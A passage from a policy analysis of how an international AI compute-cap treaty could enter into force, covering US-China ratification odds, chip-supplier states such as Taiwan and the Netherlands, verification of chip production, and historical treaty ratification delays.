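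Each state added to the list of required ratifiers lowers the chance that the treaty enters into force. If only the United States and China are required, and each has a 60 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance is 36 per cent. Adding a state with a 95 per cent chance of ratifying lowers it to 34 per cent, and adding ten such states lowers it to about 22 per cent. Drafters can therefore reasonably require one or two willing states if the treaty needs them, but not a long list for the sake of appearances.

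### When each power watches the other

Governments rarely decide independently whether to ratify an agreement, and rivals are the least likely to do so. The chance that both the United States and China ratify equals the chance that the United States ratifies multiplied by the chance that China ratifies if the United States does. If each has a 60 per cent chance overall, the chance that both ratify can be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, and would be 36 per cent if the decisions were independent. If American ratification raised China's chance to 90 per cent and American refusal cut it to 15 per cent, China's overall chance would still be 60 per cent, but the chance that both ratify would rise to 54 per cent. If each government treated the other's restraint as an opportunity to pull ahead, the chance that both ratify would fall towards 20 per cent.

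These numbers do not account for the order in which governments ratify. If each government is independently 60 per cent likely to be willing to ratify, but neither will go first, both would be willing in 36 per cent of cases. The treaty would not enter into force in any of those cases unless they arranged to ratify together.

If an AI agreement cannot enter into force until both the United States and China ratify it, neither can be bound alone, but each may still wait for the other. China could have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at almost no risk, since the treaty could not bind it before the United States joined, yet it has not done so in thirty years. Outside analysts generally assume that China is waiting for the United States. A government that ratifies first still spends political effort at home, gives up something it could have traded, and may look foolish if the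 other side never follows.

Several other missing states also base their decisions on another state's. Pakistan has tied its position to India's, and Russia withdrew to match the United States. The nine refusals may therefore amount to only three or four separate decisions. If so, the odds of entry into force are better than if all nine states decided independently, though one change of mind could also turn several states away from ratifying. Leading by example has had little effect so far. Indonesia said in 2009 that it would ratify after the United States did, but ratified in 2012 without waiting any longer. None of the remaining holdouts followed.

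### Where the United States and China stand on AI

Neither government has offered to accept a binding limit on AI, but in the autumn of 2026 they began to talk about its risks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

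ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. They match closely, except that the American text says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese text says "AI". Both promise another exchange in or by November 2026. Neither defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

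The United States and China would not need a treaty or ratification to set up a channel for sharing news of serious AI incidents, but the channel would need domestic rules before it could work well. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger.

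Expectations for November were modest. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thought an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

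Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told reporters the next day that "we're going to do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news digest, reports that Trump had earlier spoken of minimum guardrails and admitted that the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

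The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without one, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said this would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. The commitment extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment would not restrict how either country trains its models.

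It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. Xinhua did not mention one in its account of the Shenzhen meeting, and on 24 November Gilad Abiri (2026), in an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. He argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong.

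The United States is more openly hostile to binding limits than China. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump's remarks have been less consistent. BigGo Finance reports that he said he opposed strong regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders wanted regulations.

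China's public statements are more supportive of international coordination. It has promoted international AI governance through the United Nations and in 2025 proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But the November account of Xi's remarks contains no limit on training and no offer of inspections. Beijing also gives up little by supporting coordination in general while Washington refuses it, so this support is weak evidence that China would ratify a cap if the United States did.

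Other disputes could get in the way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its new export rule on remote access to AI chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China had threatened countermeasures and that the summit produced no major breakthrough. The two presidents expect to meet again in December. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested before Shenzhen that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

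A 60 per cent chance that each power ratifies is therefore much too high an estimate for a binding cap today. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that both ratify is 4 per cent if their decisions are independent, and no more than 20 per cent even if they are perfectly linked. An entry condition cannot make ratification by both likely at these odds, but it can determine what the other commitments are worth in the meantime and how much each power can demand for its consent.

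### Five designs and who gains from each

The table applies five possible designs to a compute cap, using the earlier assumption that each power has an independent 60 per cent chance of ratifying and assuming that enough other states join.

| Design | Cap binds both | Cap binds only one | Who gains bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both powers named | 36% | 0% | Whichever power wants the treaty less |
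| Either power is enough | 36% | 48% | The power that stays outside |
| Simultaneous exchange of instruments | 36% | 0% | The less eager power, and legislators who must approve |
| Both as depositaries, plus a number of others | 36% | 0% | Both powers; no single smaller state |
| Entry with one, cap suspended until the other joins | 36% | 0% | The less eager power, but only over the cap |

If the agreement cannot take effect until both the United States and China ratify it, each has a veto that the less eager one can trade for something else, as Russia did with the Kyoto Protocol. The two presidents already discuss Taiwan, American chip controls and Chinese rare earth exports when they meet, and a veto over an AI treaty would be one more thing to bargain with.

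An example shows how much the entry-into-force rule matters. Suppose a cap that binds both powers is worth 10 points to the United States and 4 to China, compared with no cap, and that they trade concessions to split any gain from agreement equally. If the treaty needs both to ratify, neither gains anything if they fail to agree. The total gain from agreement is 14, so each ends up with 7, and the United States gives China concessions worth 3.

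**Either power is enough.** Now suppose the treaty has started with the United States alone, and that this is worth 2 points to the United States and 5 to China, whose firms can catch up. China's joining would add only 7 to their combined total. Splitting that gain equally leaves the United States with 5.5 and China with 8.5, so the United States must now give concessions worth 4.5. By committing early, it has increased the concessions needed to win China's consent. The numbers are invented, and concessions in real negotiations do not transfer so neatly, but early commitment has this effect whenever the outsider gains from the other side's restraint.

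The rule's effect also depends on which country is bound. The United States holds most of the world's AI computing power, so a cap that bound only China would leave the leading developers free. A cap that bound only the United States would stop those developers and give China time to catch up, which Scher and colleagues estimated would take about six months. Nothing in the test ban's history suggests that China would quickly follow an American example, though those who believe it would might accept that risk.

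**Simultaneous exchange.** Most nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia take effect when the two countries exchange instruments of ratification after each completes its domestic approval, rather than after a set number of ratifications. New START, signed in April 2010 to limit long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force this way in Munich on 5 February 2011. Neither side is bound before the other, and neither has to leave its instrument with a depositary for years while it waits for the other to ratify.

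An exchange of ratifications still depends on both countries' approval, and the side that approves last can change the terms. The United States and Russia signed START II, which would have made deeper nuclear cuts, in January 1993. The US Senate approved it in 1996, and the Russian parliament approved it in 2000 on conditions tied to a separate treaty on missile defence. The United States never met those conditions, and the two countries never exchanged instruments of ratification. For an AI treaty with many parties, the United States and China could privately agree to deposit their instruments on the same day, as they did for the Paris Agreement. Neither would then have to go first, and the treaty would need no special wording.

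The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Article IX required ratification by the three depositary governments (Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union) and forty other states. Britain ratified in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union both deposited their instruments of ratification on 5 March 1970, and the treaty entered into force that day, twenty months after it opened for signature.

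The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it. The three named governments had sponsored the treaty and wanted it to succeed. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, were not named and did not join until 1992. Had the drafters required all five nuclear powers to ratify, as the test ban treaty later did, the treaty might not have taken effect until then. Requiring forty other states gave smaller countries some collective weight, but no single one had a veto because many more than forty were eligible.

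An AI treaty could copy the structure by making the United States and China depositaries and requiring perhaps twenty other ratifications. Copying the decision to leave out a reluctant power would be harder. The main duty in the non-proliferation treaty fell on states without nuclear weapons, and many of them were safer if their neighbours also went without, whatever China did. India still refused to join, partly because China had nuclear weapons, and tested its own device in 1974. In a compute cap the main duty falls on the leading developers themselves, so leaving out one of the two leaders would remove much of the others' reason to comply.

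The treaty could instead enter into force without one of the two powers but suspend its riskiest duty, the compute cap in Article 7, until both had joined. A clause might read: "Article 7 shall apply from the ninetieth day after both the United States of America and the People's Republic of China have become Parties, and only while both remain Parties." Incident reporting, shared testing and security standards would apply from the start to whichever states had joined.

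With the figures in the table, those lighter duties would take effect with at least one of the two powers taking part in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent if the whole treaty waited for both. In the bargaining example, the United States could ratify first without giving China any benefit from the cap, so its concessions would stay at 3 instead of rising to 4.5. China could still block the cap, but it could no longer delay the rest of the treaty.

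The London Naval Treaty of 1930 dealt with a similar problem less strictly. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on several classes of warship that France and Italy did not accept. Article 21 let any of the three exceed its limits if it judged that an outside power's new ships threatened its security. The AI clause above would be safer for whichever state ratifies first, since that state would not have to prove a threat or announce a breach of the limits.

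Suspension also has drawbacks. A government that knows the cap may never take effect risks little by ratifying, so its early ratification would be poor evidence that it is ready to stop a training run. Its laws might also be out of date by the time the other power joined, and ninety days is a short time to revise them. The words "only while both remain Parties" protect a state whose rival withdraws openly, because the cap ends on the day the withdrawal takes effect, but they don't protect a state whose rival stays in the treaty and trains in secret.

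## Should the states that make chips and chip equipment be required parties?

The United States and China train nearly all of the leading models, but neither makes all the chips it uses. The best AI chips depend on factories and machines in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These four are chip-supply states, meaning states or territories whose firms make AI chips, their memory or the equipment to produce them. Adding them to a treaty's list of required parties would give the treaty some control over the supply of new chips as soon as it took effect. It would also give four more governments a veto, and one of them, Taiwan, cannot ratify most treaties.

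### From design to data centre

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia leads the market, and AMD and Broadcom are the other large designers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the computing, at 86 per cent. Its share is nearer 60 per cent in counts that include the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Chip designers need specialised software, and three companies hold 74 per cent of the market for it. Two are American, and the third belongs to Siemens of Germany.

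A factory then prints the design onto silicon wafers. Japan is a leading source of wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and factory equipment, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which gives no figure for Japan's share. Akimitsu counts by firm instead of by country and finds that five firms supply 90 per cent of wafers and five supply 70 per cent of the equipment. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

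Taiwan's TSMC owns most advanced chip factories. In the second quarter of 2026 it had a record 72.5 per cent of contract chipmaking, the business of making chips that other companies design (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung of South Korea was second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). TSMC's share for all of 2025 was 69.9 per cent (Chang and Huang, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). These shares include simple chips for cars and household appliances. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at 92 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2021 study, and TSMC has since begun production in the United States.

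The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts second-quarter revenue shares at 50 per cent for SK hynix and 33 for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18 for the American company Micron. Samsung gained twelve points in one quarter, mostly from SK hynix, so the South Korean share rose only from 79 to 83 per cent. An entry condition that named countries would be much less sensitive to such shifts than one that named companies.

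TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a step called advanced packaging, where its share is about 90 per cent. Server makers install the finished chips in racks and ship them to data centres, mostly in the United States.

### How far China can supply itself

China has no EUV machines because the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale there in 2019. Chinese companies instead bought more than $13 billion worth of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and more than 300 are probably in use. Chinese engineers can print finer patterns than the machines normally allow by exposing each wafer several times. This costs more and spoils more chips, but it lets Huawei make its Ascend AI chips, though its output is only a small fraction of Nvidia's.

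Those factories still depend on Dutch maintenance. Without it, they would produce fewer and fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Opponents of a servicing ban argue that Chinese firms could take the machines apart and copy them.

China is closer to replacing South Korean memory. The Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that the Chinese company CXMT nearly doubled its share of the market for ordinary working memory in a year, to 7 per cent. CXMT plans to expand into high-bandwidth memory, and a new factory in Beijing should bring its capacity close to Samsung's. Neil Shah, a vice president at the market research firm Counterpoint Research, expects it to join the leading producers eventually.

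The other countries depend on China for some raw materials. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and it banned exports of gallium to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a higher price barely matters, but a factory cannot make the chip without it.

The four supplier states could therefore slow China's AI industry for some years, though probably not indefinitely. They have more leverage over countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which can afford large data centres but make no advanced chips. If the United States and China both join, those countries become the most likely source of a rival project outside the treaty.

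### Why a cap depends on the suppliers

A compute cap works only if inspectors know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' job into three tasks: keeping declared data centres within the rules, keeping new chips out of undeclared ones, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller sites. The paper uses Epoch AI's records, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named owner. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller companies and unknown buyers hold the others.

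If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty starts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories they would need to watch for AI chips at fewer than twenty. If monitoring failed, governments could stop production, because nobody can yet build a secret factory capable of making frontier AI chips.

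Without the supplier states, the number of chips made without monitoring would grow quickly. If factory monitoring began six months after a cap took effect, and world computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made during the gap would account for about 45 per cent of that capacity by the end of the six months. Many of them would go to declared data centres anyway, but inspectors could not be sure which ones had not.

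Having the suppliers as parties also makes it possible to penalise states that stay out. The drafts by Scher and colleagues and on the If Anyone Builds It website allow only parties to own or operate the AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence. That ban would have little effect if the main sellers were outside the treaty.

Some suppliers' cooperation is needed sooner than others', however. If TSMC or the South Korean memory makers escaped monitoring, untracked chips could leave their factories within weeks. Changes in the supply of ASML's machines take longer to affect chip output, because a new machine has to be installed and tuned first, and a country that stops receiving machines can keep using those it has. Taiwan's cooperation is therefore the most urgent, but Taiwan is the supplier least able to commit to it by ratifying a treaty.

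### What four more vetoes would cost

In the earlier example, the United States and China each had an independent 60 per cent chance of ratifying, so the agreement had a 36 per cent chance of entering into force. Requiring four more states to ratify would lower that to 29 per cent if each had a 95 per cent chance of doing so, or to 15 per cent if each had only an 80 per cent chance.

The suppliers' chances would depend partly on pressure from the United States and China. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the United States Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other equipment suppliers 150 days to copy American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. In November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill and insisted that export controls remain a national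 decision. China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese rules by following American ones.

A large state could also use a smaller state's veto to delay the treaty. If Beijing wanted a delay without taking the blame, it could ratify and then press South Korea or the Netherlands not to. China has put pressure on South Korea before, restricting tourism and making trouble for Korean companies after Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system. Washington could apply similar pressure through its military alliances and export licences.

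The suppliers would have money at stake as well:

- ASML earned about a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 from China, according to IO+. Its finance chief said that a full ban on servicing machines there would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent.
- TSMC earned 68 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That amounts to roughly $32 billion in three months.
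- SK hynix reportedly won about two-thirds of Nvidia's orders for the newest high-bandwidth memory, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026), whose figures come from unnamed industry sources.

Some of these sales would continue under a cap, because existing AI services would still need chips and the MIRI draft allows monitored factories to keep operating. But a cap would probably remove much of the growth the companies are investing for.

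Most of these losses would come from the cap itself, whether or not the suppliers were required parties. A South Korean government that expected the cap to start anyway might prefer to join and influence it. This is a reason to give suppliers a say in how the treaty operates, which does not require a veto over its start. The MIRI draft goes slightly in this direction. Its Executive Council can invite other parties into its discussions, and Scher and colleagues expect that the council may expand to include states with particular leverage over AI development.

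### Whether Taiwan could count

The United Nations General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and the Secretary-General follows the Assembly's position when he acts as depositary. In 2007 he refused Taiwan's instrument of accession to the convention on discrimination against women. If he were depositary of an AI treaty that listed Taiwan as a required party, the treaty could never enter into force.

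Beijing would object to listing Taiwan as a required party because it regards Taiwan as part of China. A treaty normally covers a party's whole territory, so China might argue that its own ratification already included Taiwan. The entry-into-force condition would then look satisfied, even though Beijing has no authority over TSMC's factories and could not let inspectors into them.

Some international bodies have found wording that both China and Taiwan accept. The Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization (1994) is open to any state or "separate customs territory" with full autonomy in its external trade. Taiwan joined under that description on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China. The order mattered to Beijing, and governments had agreed in 1992 that China should enter first. A fisheries convention for the western and central Pacific, adopted in 2000, refers to "fishing entities",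 and Taiwan takes part under that name in the decisions of its commission, to which China also belongs.

| Arrangement | How Taiwan takes part | Could its consent count towards entry into force? |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | Member, as a separate customs territory | No, because the organisation already existed |
| Information Technology Agreement, 1996 | Participant, as a separate customs territory | Yes, through its share of trade |
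| Western and Central Pacific fisheries convention, 2000 | Fishing entity bound by its own written instrument | No, because it could give its consent only after entry into force |
| Nuclear safeguards | Agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency | No |

The closest precedent is the Information Technology Agreement, which abolished tariffs on computers, semiconductors and related goods. It could start only if participants with about 90 per cent of world trade in those goods had accepted it by 1 April 1997. Taiwan, not yet a member of the World Trade Organization, was an original participant, and its trade counted towards the 90 per cent without the agreement calling it a state. But the agreement dealt with tariffs, which any customs territory controls, and China did not join until 2003. An AI treaty that needs China's consent from the beginning would first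 need China to agree to the wording on Taiwan.

The fisheries formula would be less useful for this purpose. It let a fishing entity accept the rules only once the convention was in force, so its drafters did not have to decide whether Taiwan's consent could count toward bringing the convention into force. An AI treaty could copy the formula to bring Taiwan in afterwards, but it could not use it unchanged to make Taiwan's consent a condition of entry into force.

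Scher and colleagues prefer the nuclear safeguards model, because Taiwan accepts inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The precedent is slightly weaker than this suggests, because the government in Taipei had already accepted the treaty's duties. It deposited its ratification in Washington in January 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations. When Beijing joined the treaty in 1992, it declared that ratification illegal and void. Inspections have continued anyway, which suggests that China can tolerate practical arrangements even where it rejects their legal basis.

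This tolerance has limits. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but its relations with Beijing then worsened and it has not been invited since. It remained in the World Trade Organization because it is a member and does not need an invitation. If Taiwan's participation in an AI treaty depended on a yearly invitation, chip tracking could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

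The nationality of the inspectors may be harder to settle than Taiwan's title. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would check compliance themselves, alongside the technical body. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories. Inspectors from other countries could inspect them instead, but China would then have to rely on their reports about the plants that supply its main rival.

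An entry condition could avoid the question of Taiwan's statehood by requiring an act other than ratification. The treaty could take effect only after the depositary receives a written undertaking to track AI chips "from the authority that licenses exports in each customs territory listed in Annex C". The United Nations Secretary-General might refuse the document, so a national government or the head of the new agency could serve as depositary. New Zealand is the depositary for the fisheries convention. The undertaking would need support in Taiwan's own law, for which there is some precedent. In 2009 Taiwan's legislature gave two UN human rights covenants domestic force. The UN rejected Taiwan's ratifications a few months later, but Taipei has since invited foreign experts to review its record.

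This wording would reduce the legal difficulty but leave Taiwan with a veto. Taiwan might use it to seek security guarantees, and Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that needed Taipei's consent to enter into force.

### Dutch consent and the European Union

A list of customs territories would also create a problem for the Netherlands, which belongs to the customs union of the European Union (EU). The Netherlands can ratify treaties as a state, but it could not decide alone on everything an AI treaty would cover.

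A treaty with export controls, limits on training and inspections of sensitive sites would probably need the consent of both the EU and its member states, which EU lawyers call a mixed agreement. The EU has exclusive power over trade policy, including the common rules on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It also has exclusive power to conclude international agreements that could affect its common rules, which now include the AI Act, its main law on AI. But national security remains the responsibility of each member state. National authorities also issue the export licences and may add their own controls for reasons of public security, as the Dutch government did in 2023 when it restricted sales of some DUV machines.

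If the entry condition named only the Netherlands, the Dutch parliament could be ready to approve the agreement while the government still waited for EU authorisation. EU members faced this kind of wait with the Arms Trade Treaty, which is open only to states. It opened for signature in June 2013, but parts of it fell under the EU's trade powers, so members could not ratify it until the Council, where their governments meet, authorised them in March 2014.

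If the condition also named the EU, governments with no chip industry could gain influence over the date, because the EU usually concludes a mixed agreement with a single outside country only after every member has ratified it. The Netherlands delayed the EU's association agreement with Ukraine after Dutch voters rejected it in an April 2016 referendum, and the agreement did not enter fully into force until September 2017. But the EU can move faster when its governments want to. It deposited its instrument for the Paris Agreement in October 2016, when only seven of its members were ready to deposit theirs.

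Drafters could shorten the wait by asking the Council to authorise member states to ratify as soon as the text is final. The clause could then count the Dutch ratification alone, and the EU could join later and declare which duties fell under its powers. Even so, Dutch ratification would be slower and less predictable than one might expect from a single required state.

### A suppliers' group

Supplier states could cooperate without joining the treaty. The model most often suggested is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with the help of imported civilian technology. Seven exporting governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met the following year to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. It has no founding treaty, so it could begin work without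 ratification. Members agree on guidelines and lists of controlled goods by consensus, and each applies them through its own export licences.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled partly on nuclear agreements. Its members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that an international agency had found to comply with its safety rules. Belfield argues that the agreement would need the active participation of only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in AI chipmaking have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' lists. Buyers could not avoid the controls by stockpiling, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. A basic register of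 chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Taiwan would fit into such an arrangement much more easily than into a treaty. It belongs to none of the existing export control groups, but it adopts their control lists in its own law. It could do the same for AI chips without anyone having to decide whether it is a state.

The arrangement would be easier to start than a treaty but easier to leave, because a member could change its licensing policy without breaking international law. Belfield acknowledges that it would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that buyers such as the United Arab Emirates might resent rules written by the sellers. The greatest difficulty is China, because all five suppliers work with Washington on export controls, and a Chinese government that accepted a cap would be relying on its rival's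 partners for chips. Belfield replies that the proposal would at least offer China a way out of the present controls.

China could instead become a member, as the Soviet Union did when it helped found the nuclear group. China would bring its gallium and its chip industry. It would also have a say in the lists, although under a consensus rule it could block them. A group that excludes China makes sense while China has not accepted the treaty, but it would be poorly suited to a cap that binds both powers.

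### Tying supplier cooperation to particular duties

The other substitute would keep supplier conditions in the treaty but attach them only to the duties that depend on chip suppliers. Incident reporting and shared testing do not depend on chip factories, so they could start as soon as the general entry condition was met. For chip tracking, the clause might read: "Article 9 shall apply from the thirtieth day after the Director-General certifies that inspectors are monitoring production at every plant listed in Annex C." The annex would list plants in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, and the Chinese plants that make Huawei's chips, so China's industry would face the same inspections as its rivals.

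This condition depends on a fact that inspectors can check. The legal basis on which TSMC admits them does not matter, whether it is Taiwanese law, an agreement with the new agency or a contract with its American customers. A supplier could still delay chip tracking by refusing entry, but it could not stop the rest of the treaty from taking effect.

The cap's start date is harder to set. Making the cap wait for every listed factory would let any supplier block the treaty's most important duty, but starting it sooner would let the pool of untracked chips grow quickly. A reasonable compromise would start the cap once the United States and China had both joined, and let either suspend it if monitoring of the main factories had not begun within six months. A longer grace period would be hard to justify, because chips made within those six months could already account for almost half of the world's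 AI computing power. The two countries would have a strong reason to win the suppliers' cooperation before ratifying, and together they have more leverage over suppliers than an entry condition could provide.

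## How slow is ratification compared with the growth of AI capability?

Hardly any major treaty has entered into force within six months, and even six months is a long time for a compute cap to run without chip monitoring. Each ratification lag in the table runs from the day the treaty opened for signature to the day it entered into force.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entry condition met | In force | Ratification lag | Wait written into the text |
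|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | 5 October 2016 | 4 November 2016 | 6 months | 30 days |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2011 | 10 months | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 5 March 1970 | 20 months | None |
| High seas treaty | 20 September 2023 | 19 September 2025 | 17 January 2026 | 28 months | 120 days |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 31 October 1996 | 29 April 1997 | 51 months | 180 days, and at least two years after opening |
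| Kyoto Protocol | 16 March 1998 | 18 November 2004 | 16 February 2005 | 83 months | 90 days |
| Test-ban treaty | 24 September 1996 | Not met | Not in force | About 30 years so far | 180 days, and at least two years after opening |

The ratification lag does not include the time spent negotiating. Governments talked for nearly two decades before they adopted the high seas treaty, which protects marine life beyond national waters, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. New START was much faster, entering into force 22 months after Presidents Obama and Medvedev issued a joint statement in London on 1 April 2009.

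### Delay in the text and delay at home

Drafters choose part of the delay. Article XXI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Department of State's *Entry into Force*, required a 180-day wait after the 65th ratification and at least two years between opening for signature and entry into force. The two-year minimum had no effect, because the 65th ratification, Hungary's, came on 31 October 1996, about 21 months after the minimum had expired (Herby 1997, *Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force*). The 180-day wait therefore accounts for six of the 51 months between opening for signature and entry into force, and governments' slowness to ratify accounts for the other 45.

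The high seas treaty shows a similar split. It took 24 months to collect sixty ratifications and entered into force four months later. IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* records that Palau ratified first, on 22 January 2024, so it waited almost two years for the treaty to bind it. Once the starting date was certain, states joined about twice as fast as before, taking the treaty from 61 ratifications on 19 September 2025 to 83 parties on 17 January 2026. Some of the later states probably wanted a seat at the first meeting of the parties.

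The Kyoto Protocol took seven years to enter into force. Most of that time was spent finishing its rules and bargaining with Russia, and only the last ninety days were the waiting period the treaty required after enough states had ratified. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still needs nine ratifications, and it would enter into force 180 days after the last of them.

New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no waiting period in their texts, so the delays before they took effect came entirely from governments. The US Senate consented to New START on 22 December 2010, more than eight months after the signing, according to the US Department of Defense. The upper house of the Russian parliament followed on 26 January 2011, according to Arms Control Today's *New START in Force; Missile Defense Looms*, and the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification ten days later.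 The Senate also required the president to pledge, before the treaty could enter into force, to seek further negotiations with Russia.

By contrast, nearly twelve of the twenty months the United States took to complete ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty came after the Senate had consented. The Bureau of Nonproliferation's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* dates the Senate's consent to 13 March 1969, President Nixon's ratification to 24 November, and the deposit of the US instrument to 5 March 1970. Washington and Moscow were coordinating their steps, so a faster Senate would have saved little time unless Moscow had also moved sooner.

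### What predicts speed

In the wider sample in Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, the 21 agreements that were not mainly about intellectual property took an average of 3.42 years to enter into force after they were agreed. The median was 1.86 years, or about 22 months, because a few very slow treaties pull the average up. Both figures understate the delay because they exclude treaties that have never entered into force, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

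*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, a study covering 1976 to 2020, found that states were slower to join treaties with a high degree of obligation. This is consistent with the earlier finding that specific commitments barely reduced participation, since states that join late still count as participants. A binding compute cap with inspections would impose a high degree of obligation, and for AI, late ratification may be almost as harmful as none.

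Domestic politics also affects the speed of ratification. *Delayed ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2013) tested possible causes of delay in bilateral investment treaties, including domestic constraints on the executive and how well governments anticipate difficulties at home. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, found that 75.8 per cent of such treaties concluded between 1959 and 2005 had entered into force by the time of its survey. It reported that domestic ratification takes from a few months to several years, and that the date of entry into force depends on the slower country.

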